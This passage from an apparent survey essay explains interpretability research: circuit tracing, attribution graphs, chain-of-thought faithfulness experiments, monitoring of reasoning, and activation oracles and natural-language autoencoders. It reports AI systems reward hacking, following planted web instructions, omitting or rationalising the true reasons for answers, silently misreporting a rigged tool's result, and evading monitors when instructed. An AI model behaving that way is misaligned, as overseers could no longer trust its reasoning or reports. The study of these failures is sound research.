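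Just before the last step of layer 18, swapping the state for the month or for the number of months had the predicted effect more than 95% of the time. Immediately after that step, the success rate for the month fell by about 80 points, as one would expect if the model had already used the information. The researchers then copied states between different tasks. When they copied the state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February", and such swaps worked about as often as the model answers these questions correctly anyway. Copying a state from a question about months into a sum made the model output the predicted number in over 60% of cases, and never a month. (That figure includes a strange error in which the model gave 114 instead of 14.)

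This account also helps locate faults. The model often fails on questions such as "what is twenty months after October?" When the researchers took the model's internal state from questions it had answered wrongly and copied it into an addition problem, the model gave the correct total (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month, which a list of its wrong answers would not have shown.

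The method can also fail to support a plausible account. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for carrying in Olmo-3-7B, an open model, as it added multi-digit numbers. Probes could read the carries from the activations. But when Dalton swapped the states that seemed to hold them, the finished model gave the predicted answer in only 12.5% of 64 cases, and a version from an earlier stage of training did so in 1.6%. Copying whole activations never worked. The model may not carry the way people do, or the swaps may have missed the states it uses to carry. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, so a failed swap is much less informative than a successful one.

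### Finding the parts

Swaps can only test a program that somebody has already thought of. Nobody at the hospital has thought of note length, so researchers there would need to start from the network and look for its parts. Single neurons are hard to use as the parts because, according to a common theory, models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons.

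A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this. It rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, and then rebuilds the activation from those features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the first half as

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

where x is the activation, f is the list of feature strengths, and W, b and c are learned numbers. The function g usually sets negative values to zero. The list f is longer than x, but almost all of its entries are zero, because training penalizes the autoencoder for using many features as well as for rebuilding the activation badly. A researcher then reads passages in which a feature is active and gives it a label, such as "Texas". To check the label, the researcher strengthens or weakens the feature inside the model and sees whether the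 output changes accordingly.

Researchers check a circuit, the set of connected parts behind a particular behaviour, by fixing everything outside it at its average activation and measuring how much of the behaviour survives:

score = (circuit alone − everything averaged) / (whole model − everything averaged)

Suppose that after "The parents" the whole model prefers "are" to "is" by 5 points. The preference falls to 1 point when every part is held at its average value, and to 4.6 points when only the circuit works normally. The circuit's score is then (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. A second test removes the circuit and keeps everything else, and this score should be close to zero. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect scores on subject-verb agreement. Circuit researchers call the first score "faithfulness", but it is narrower than faithfulness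 as used so far. A high score shows that the parts are sufficient for the behaviour, but a description of what they do could still be wrong.

An attribution graph maps the steps behind a single output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*:

1. Train a "transcoder". An autoencoder rebuilds an activation, but a transcoder uses features to imitate the part of each layer that transforms tokens separately. For Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest had 30 million features.
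2. Put the transcoder in place of those parts of the model. The result is a "replacement model" whose steps people can label.
3. For the prompt under study, copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Add "error nodes" to make up any remaining difference, so that the two models give exactly the same output.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
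5. Remove the weak contributions and group related features by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers test it by changing the same features in Claude itself. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Claude seems to use both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

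Arora and colleagues found a similar circuit in Llama, using neurons instead of learned features. They picked out 23 neurons in six groups, and altering five of the groups changed the model's top answer as expected from each group's label. Two teams found much the same steps in different models, using different kinds of parts, which is good evidence that the steps are real.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

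Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the attribution graph showed a different one.

Claude had made two calculations side by side. One estimated the size of the total, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

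To check this, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. Claude then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. A clearer result is that suppressing the features for either last digit left the estimate of the total mostly intact, so the two calculations are largely separate.

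Claude's explanation was partly right, since Claude did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but it was wrong about where the 9 in 95 came from. A test of prediction would hardly detect this error, because someone who believed the explanation would expect correct answers to other two-digit sums, and Claude usually gives them. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. This was one exchange with a model released in 2024, so it shows that such a mismatch can happen but not how common it is.

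Even a well-informed explainer would find it hard to describe the internal mechanism in a sentence. The philosophical paper *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) observes that researchers find several interacting mechanisms, although a single label such as "addition" suggests one self-contained mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms for almost every prompt they examined.

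### How often the graphs succeed

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They published the successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Their estimate of a quarter is rough, since it depends on which prompts they chose and what they found satisfying. Still, the method would probably fail for a doctor who needs an explanation of one particular rating.

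Reading a graph also takes considerable time and skill. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outsiders make graphs for popular open-weight models. Researchers have since begun to automate the interpretation. Arora and colleagues followed their work on neurons with *ADAG* (2026), a system that traces a circuit, groups its parts and describes each group in words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to group and label the parts, so far on one model and a small set of tasks.

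Labels can be wrong no matter who writes them. Arithmetic features are unusually easy to label because researchers can check them on every possible two-digit sum. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" meant "the sum ends in 5". They expect labelling to be much harder for features connected with refusing requests, where nobody can list all the cases.

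### What the features leave out

Features do not capture everything in a model. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The missing part appears in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret, and it can be the most important part. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. Transcoders do worst on unusual text like this, which people also use to get round a model's safeguards.

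Arora and colleagues reply that researchers should go back to neurons, which are the model's own parts and so introduce no reconstruction error. With better measurements of each neuron's contribution, they got circuits about as small as those made from autoencoder features, although the usual objection was that neuron circuits would be far too large. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons harder to interpret than features, but Arora and colleagues answer that this comparison kept only the most active neurons and never put neurons directly into the same tracing method. They concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. Another response is to train networks with fewer connections.

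Both methods treat the attention patterns as given, so using neurons leaves a second problem unsolved. When Claude chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it said "B" because of a feature active on the correct option, but not how Claude had identified that option. Ameisen and colleagues say that this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

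### Whether the replacement works like the original

A replacement model may also reach the right output by different steps from the original model's. For the prompt "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to…", one kind of transcoder produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The kind that Ameisen and colleagues prefer, whose features can act on all later layers at once, reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but wrong about these steps if the original model does pass through the chain.

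Rebuilding activations accurately also does not guarantee the right behaviour. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) trained a small module to edit a model's activations so that it would respond as if someone had added a suggestion to the prompt or removed one. In a DeepSeek model, a module trained to match the activations reproduced 20.4% of the change in the model's output probabilities, compared with 47.8% for one trained to match the outputs directly. Transcoders are a different kind of module, but they also learn by matching internal values.

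The best defence is that the researchers test their conclusions on the original model. Replacing "Texas" with "California" produced "Sacramento" in Claude itself, whatever the faults of the replacement model. Across many pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graphs correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first feature. But the interventions were coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, often by more than would occur naturally, and used whichever layer gave the largest effect. When they made the same change in both models, the responses were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly after that. The evidence therefore supports the main steps in the published examples much better than the finer details of the graphs.

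### Inputs that nobody has traced

The case for this view was that knowing a model's mechanism lets researchers predict what it will do on untested inputs. Yet researchers find mechanisms by running the model on particular inputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested how well circuits work on new prompts. The researchers ran automatic circuit-finding methods 30 times per task, with 100 prompts each time, and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. A circuit with a better faithfulness score could do worse on new prompts than one with a lower score. The standard check can therefore lead researchers to discard the better circuit. Several different programs can also pass the same set of swaps.

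Some mechanisms do carry over to very different inputs. Feucht and colleagues located directions in Llama's activations using only addition problems, and used them to change its answers about months, weekdays and hours, although they had to amplify the signal tenfold. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude's feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, a kind of text that a researcher studying arithmetic would be unlikely to test. Given the journal's founding date, volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the feature helped Claude predict the final 5. When the researchers substituted the feature for numbers ending in 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998.

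This doesn't yet help an auditor looking for a rare fault. An attribution graph normally shows only the features active on the prompt, so a feature that responds to a rare trigger won't appear unless someone happens to include the trigger. In principle, researchers could instead study the connections between features that hold for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues did this successfully for addition, but found most such connections hard to understand. Many link features that are never active together, so they have no effect on what the model does.

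## The view that a model's written reasoning can explain it

Tracing a mechanism takes specialists, and even they usually fail. But many current models write pages of reasoning before they answer, and anyone allowed to see this text can read it. Nobody has to label features, and the explanation takes almost no extra work to produce because the model writes the reasoning anyway. The reasoning can also reveal things that nobody thought to test for. Models that cheated on a task or obeyed instructions planted on a website have often written lines such as "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". These examples come from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

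A model's written reasoning is easy to obtain and read, but that doesn't make it faithful. The best argument that it can be faithful is that on hard tasks a model can't reach the answer without writing out steps, so those steps help produce the answer.

### Why hard tasks need written steps

A model can't send a result from a late layer back to an early one, except by writing a token and reading it on the next pass. Suppose a puzzle takes 200 steps, each needing the result of the one before, and a model can do at most 50 steps in one pass. The model then has to write down intermediate results at least three times. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe the chain of thought as working memory.

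*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, states the limit more formally. Without written steps, a standard transformer (the kind of network behind nearly all language models) does a fixed depth of computation per token. It can therefore solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length.

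Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to this argument. It shows that the text contains information the model needs, but not that people can understand it. They expect people to understand it by default, because models learn to write from human language. A model may also do relevant reasoning without writing it down, even on a hard task. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider monitoring less reliable when it depends on this habit than when the model has to write its reasoning out.

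A short note could lead the hospital's model to rate a patient "low risk" in a single pass, without any written reasoning. The model could then write a paragraph about the normal ECG. The argument from necessity is much stronger for a long calculation or a plan to sabotage a project than for a simple bias like this one.

### Reasoning before the answer and justification after it

A model computes its answer partly from the text it writes beforehand, so changing that text can change the answer. A justification written after the answer can't have caused it, but may still be an accurate report of how the model reached it. It can also be wrong, as when Claude said it had carried the 1 to add 36 and 59.

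Training also affects a model's reasoning and its answers differently. Korbak and colleagues explain that developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and don't directly reward or penalize the reasoning. The reasoning can therefore contain things that the model has learned not to put in its answers.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the reasoning with the final response in 10,506 cases where 12 open-weight models had followed a misleading hint. Young searched both for words connected with the hint, such as "professor".

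| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and final response | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Final response only | 0.5% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the words appeared in 93% of the reasoning and in none of the 819 final responses. A word search is crude, since listed words such as "source" and "consistent" can appear for unrelated reasons, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. The gap matters because the companies behind closed models hide the raw reasoning, as *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) points out. A doctor using such a model may see only the final response, the less informative of the two texts.

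### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer may not affect that answer, because the answer may already be determined. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how often this happens by altering the reasoning of a model with 175 billion weights.

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model evidently used the altered text, because it reached 6%. That was not one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

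The researchers also cut the reasoning short at different points and asked for an answer. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Reasoning also raised the model's accuracy from 28% to 43% on algebra but left it at 96% on the easiest science questions, as one would expect if models rely on written steps when they need them. The pattern didn't hold for a set of logic questions, where reasoning hardly improved accuracy, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra.

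Two further tests checked whether the written reasoning concealed some other process. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy did not improve over answering directly, so the model was not simply using the extra tokens for hidden computation. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, which is evidence against information being encoded in the phrasing. They also found that larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks, but *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* notes that this result came from a single family of proprietary models.

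### Planted hints

Even reasoning that affects the answer can leave out something else that affected it. Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by adding biasing features, such as a suggested answer, to prompts. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention the bias. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result rules out the simple account in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning alone leads to the answer.

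The experiment has since become the usual test of written reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it as follows:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researcher picks one of the wrong answers at random, adds a hint in its favour and asks again. The hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
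4. Another language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it presents the hint as something the answer depends on. The share of cases that pass is the faithfulness rate.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues. According to Young, they found that when hints had changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

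Young's own results, from 12 open-weight models and 10,276 changed answers, are less bleak. The rate averaged 69.7% and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended little on model size but heavily on the kind of hint and the scoring method. The table compares the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with a second method that looked for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

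| Hint | Sonnet 4 | Key phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects the answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. A model can mention the professor without treating the professor's opinion as a reason, and the two methods score such cases differently. Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice its earlier result. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. A figure such as "25% faithful" therefore describes a model together with a set of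 hints and a judge, not the model alone.

The third step can also go wrong, because a model that is unsure between two options may switch for some reason other than the hint. The experiment will then wrongly count its reasoning as unfaithful for omitting a hint that had no effect. Anthropic has said in its system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, that the test no longer works on newer models because they no longer use the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this.

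### Unfaithful reasoning without a hint

Few real prompts contain a false tip from a professor. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions by asking each one in both directions. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts, arguing in the published example that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks acceptable alone, but the model applied a different standard each time to reach the same answer.

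The researchers used 4,834 such pairs, mostly about obscure films, books and places, and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the difference matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no".

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
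| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

These rates probably underestimate how common such reasoning is, because the strict criterion excludes milder cases. But the reasoning in some of the pairs may be faithful, since rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and those facts may then determine its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that they have not settled whether the reasoning led to the answer or the answer to the reasoning. But they report that probes could partly detect the lean towards "yes" or "no" in a model's activations before it had written any reasoning, which suggests that at least some of the reasoning was written to fit an answer.

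They found a different fault in hard mathematics problems. Asked for all the values of *n* that satisfy certain conditions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without extended reasoning) tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for *n* of 2 or more. The final answer was correct, but the text contained no such examination.

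### Clues that need working out

Most of these experiments give hints so simple that a model can use them without writing anything. They therefore test whether a model habitually writes down its reasoning, but not the argument from necessity. The evaluation group METR addressed this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by making the hints harder.

METR chose mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts and whose answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. It then added one of 131 clues. One clue was a record of a software change in which the expected answer was the length of a Latin sentence plus 4,002. For each clue, METR measured how confidently the model could work it out without written reasoning. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

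Among 21,272 responses in which the model needed written steps to understand the clue, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue. This strongly supports the argument from necessity, but METR used a relaxed standard. A model would pass if it wrote out the calculation, even if it claimed to have seen it in a dream. When METR required the model to mention the clue, the reasoning often failed to do so, even when the clue was complex.

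METR also tested whether the reasoning was informative when it was incomplete. Another model, OpenAI's o3, saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and judged whether the first model had solved the problem honestly. It detected 99.3% of the responses that had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. Even for the simplest clues, the detection rate was about 99%. One of METR's invented examples suggests how this is possible. A model fails to solve a problem and then writes that divine inspiration gave it the answer 23. The explanation is false, but a reader can tell that the model did not work out the answer.

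A safety monitor may only need to detect that something is wrong, which is easier than finding the cause. But a doctor who wants to know why a patient received a certain rating needs to know the cause. METR also used an unnatural prompt to get the models it tested to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them otherwise. METR acknowledges that this may have made the models mention the clues unusually often.

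### Whether an unmentioned hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Many researchers already treat written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against doing so, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret models. Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that the hint experiments confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text can't report every influence on a network's answer, so leaving one out does not make the rest false.

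They repeated the hint experiment on three small models and found that at least 80% of the reasoning failed in every setting. They then ran other tests on the reasoning that had failed. Replacing it with three dots changed the answer in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so the reasoning had affected some of the answers. In another test, they trained a model to forget a single step of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For one Llama model, at least half of the reasoning they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

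Next they generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* responses mentions the hint:

faithful@k = average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here *n* is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, *c* is how many of those mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. With the professor hint, one model's score approached 0.9 for 16 responses. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as evidence that the model usually reasons about the hint but often does not mention it.

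This is weak evidence. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the score for 16 responses would be 0.9, but a person normally reads only one. The score also rises with *k* if a model ever mentions the hint, whatever the reason it omits the hint in other responses. The score hardly rose in the small models for two less conspicuous hints.

Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

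direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

Suppose *p* is normally 10%. It rises to 30% if the researcher adds the hint but keeps the original reasoning, and to 35% if they leave out the hint but insert the reasoning that the model wrote with it. The hint's direct effect is then 20 percentage points, and its indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 25. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every task, although the reasoning did not mention the professor. The model that judged whether reasoning mentioned a hint was unreliable, but the results of the dots and forgetting tests held when Zaman and Srivastava kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

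Reasoning that omits a hint can still be a real cause of the answer. Such reasoning is therefore not always an idle rationalization, but that doesn't make it a good explanation. In the hospital, a short note might lead the model to write a paragraph about reassuring findings, which might then lead it to answer "low risk". The paragraph would be part of the process that produced the answer, but it would still mislead the doctor about how the model would respond to a longer note. An omission is harmless only if the reader doesn't need to know about the thing omitted, and in a hint experiment the hint is by design what changed the answer.

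### More computation without writing

Korbak and colleagues warn that if developers reward reasoning for how it looks, the text may reflect less faithfully how a model reaches its decisions. Developers could also make written reasoning less useful as an explanation by building models that need to write less. For example, a model can pass each token through some of the same layers several times, which adds steps that nobody can read. OpenAI reportedly used this method, called recurrent depth, in part of its Astra model (Kahn, 2026, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts*).

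Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in Astra is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* Outsiders can't check such statements without an agreed measure. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how many successive steps a model can perform without writing anything down.

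Depth only sets an upper limit, however, and a better-trained model can do more within it. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes Astra as much better than its predecessor at tasks done with no written reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* used a custom tool to get several leading models to write out intermediate reasoning, and found that Astra worked out elementary steps internally and wrote down only the crucial ones. The text obtained this way may differ from Astra's hidden reasoning, though the study first compared the two kinds of text on open models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade its monitors when instructed to, but found no sign of reasoning concealed within ordinary text, which suggests that the risk lies mainly in tasks that need little reasoning. More tasks will fall into that group as models improve, so METR's result of three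 failures in 21,272 may not hold for newer models.

Training for brevity has a similar effect. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly and had another model rate the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. On graduate-level science questions the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then tried to reverse the loss by generating several responses to each question and rewarding reasoning according to

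reward = [log P(output | its own reasoning) − log(average P(output | each response's reasoning))] / length of output

The reward is positive when a response's own reasoning makes its output more probable than the reasoning from other responses does on average, and zero when the output is equally probable after every piece of reasoning. Training with this reward recovered 56% of the lost score while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Unlike Hase and Potts's training on counterfactual prediction, the method doesn't require anyone to choose in advance which influences the reasoning should reveal. But the reward measures only how well the reasoning predicts the output, and reasoning that only stated the answer would also predict it well. The ratings for completeness are therefore better evidence of improvement than the reward.

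## The view that a second model can translate internal states into words

A model's written reasoning can omit anything the model doesn't need to write down. Attribution graphs avoid this problem because they come from the model's internal states, but specialists have to label and interpret them. Supporters of a fourth view think a second language model can learn to take an activation and describe in English what it represents.

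Translating internal states into words would combine the expressiveness of ordinary language with evidence from inside the model. At the hospital, researchers could translate the activation at the end of the nurse's note into a phrase such as "brief note, probably a minor complaint". A doctor could read the phrase, and nobody would need to suspect beforehand that the note's length mattered. The phrase would also come from the model's state when it rated the patient, rather than from its later account of itself. A separately trained second model might even report something that the first had learned to conceal.

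### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, the "target model". Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder to

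h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

where v is the activation from the target model and the bars denote the length of a vector. The added part points in the same direction as v but is as long as h, so activations of very different sizes all have a similar influence. The oracle then answers the question in the usual way, one token at a time.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about conversations in which hidden instructions told the target model to behave in a certain way, such as "What is the assistant's tone?";
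- yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive;
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that the activations came from.

The third kind needs no human labels, so researchers can produce as much of it as they like from any text.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models trained to hold hidden information. In one test, the target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, the target model had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle received only the activations for "My name is" followed by a name. Asked about the person's favourite food, sport and so on, the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku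 was right 35% of the time. Untrained copies of the open models were right about 5% of the time. The facts were not in the text, so the oracles must have found some of them in the activations, although they had never trained on activations from a model altered in this way.

### Where oracles go wrong

An oracle that is right 21% of the time gives wrong answers the rest of the time instead of declining to answer. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess because they were not trained to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the answers are often too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently false when a researcher pushes for details. It attributes many apparent successes to "text inversion", in which the oracle works out the nearby text from the activation and gives an answer that anyone who had read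 that text could give.

Anthropic describes a related risk. A model may represent several details about a user without representing that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess where users come from might infer the user's nationality from those details, and a researcher would then wrongly attribute that inference to the model.

Better training data helps with some of this. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had another model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from its activations. Training on these questions, along with some changes to how the oracle receives activations, made its answers less vague and reduced false details, although they call the gains in capability marginal. They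 also suggest asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight agree. On a version of the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced enough agreement to keep an answer.

Other problems are harder to filter out by repetition. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that further training has left unable to put particular concepts into words, even when an activation contains them. The wording of the question matters too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the options reversed, because their order can bias the answer. Any question also gives the oracle information it can use to make a plausible guess.

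### Natural-language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) dropped the question in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which Anthropic published in May 2026. Their method uses two models. A "verbalizer" receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it, and a "reconstructor" tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations, but from features that someone must label afterwards, whereas the intermediate form here is already English.

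Both models start as copies of the target model, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. Training aims to minimize the loss

L = average of |h − R(z)|²

where h is the activation, z is the text the verbalizer writes about it, and R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from the text. The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1. Training has two stages:

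1. *Warm start.* An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never met an activation in the place of a word. The researchers therefore cut passages of text short at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
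2. *Reinforcement learning.* The verbalizer now writes its own descriptions, and training makes a description more probable the better the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-start style helps to keep the text readable. Meanwhile, the reconstructor continues to learn from the new descriptions.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

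FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − m|²)

where m is the average activation. Suppose that guessing m every time gives an average squared error of 0.50, and the reconstructor's error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.70. The warm start alone typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't reward true or even readable descriptions. The descriptions proved useful anyway. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The verbalizer's text referred to Russian well before the reply began, and often before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.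 An oracle could have answered a question about Russian, but only if someone had thought to ask it.

Researchers can also test a description by editing it. In one test, Claude was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The description had evidently captured something that affected the rhyme.

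### The tool that returned 492

In the researchers' most instructive case, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

The transcript is consistent with several explanations, such as Claude misreading the tool's output, or checking it and silently correcting it. The verbalizer's text suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and used that answer in its reply instead of the tool's result. At the token where Claude misreported the result, the text also referred to deception and to the answer being incorrect. These references were absent from the preceding tokens, so the researchers concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

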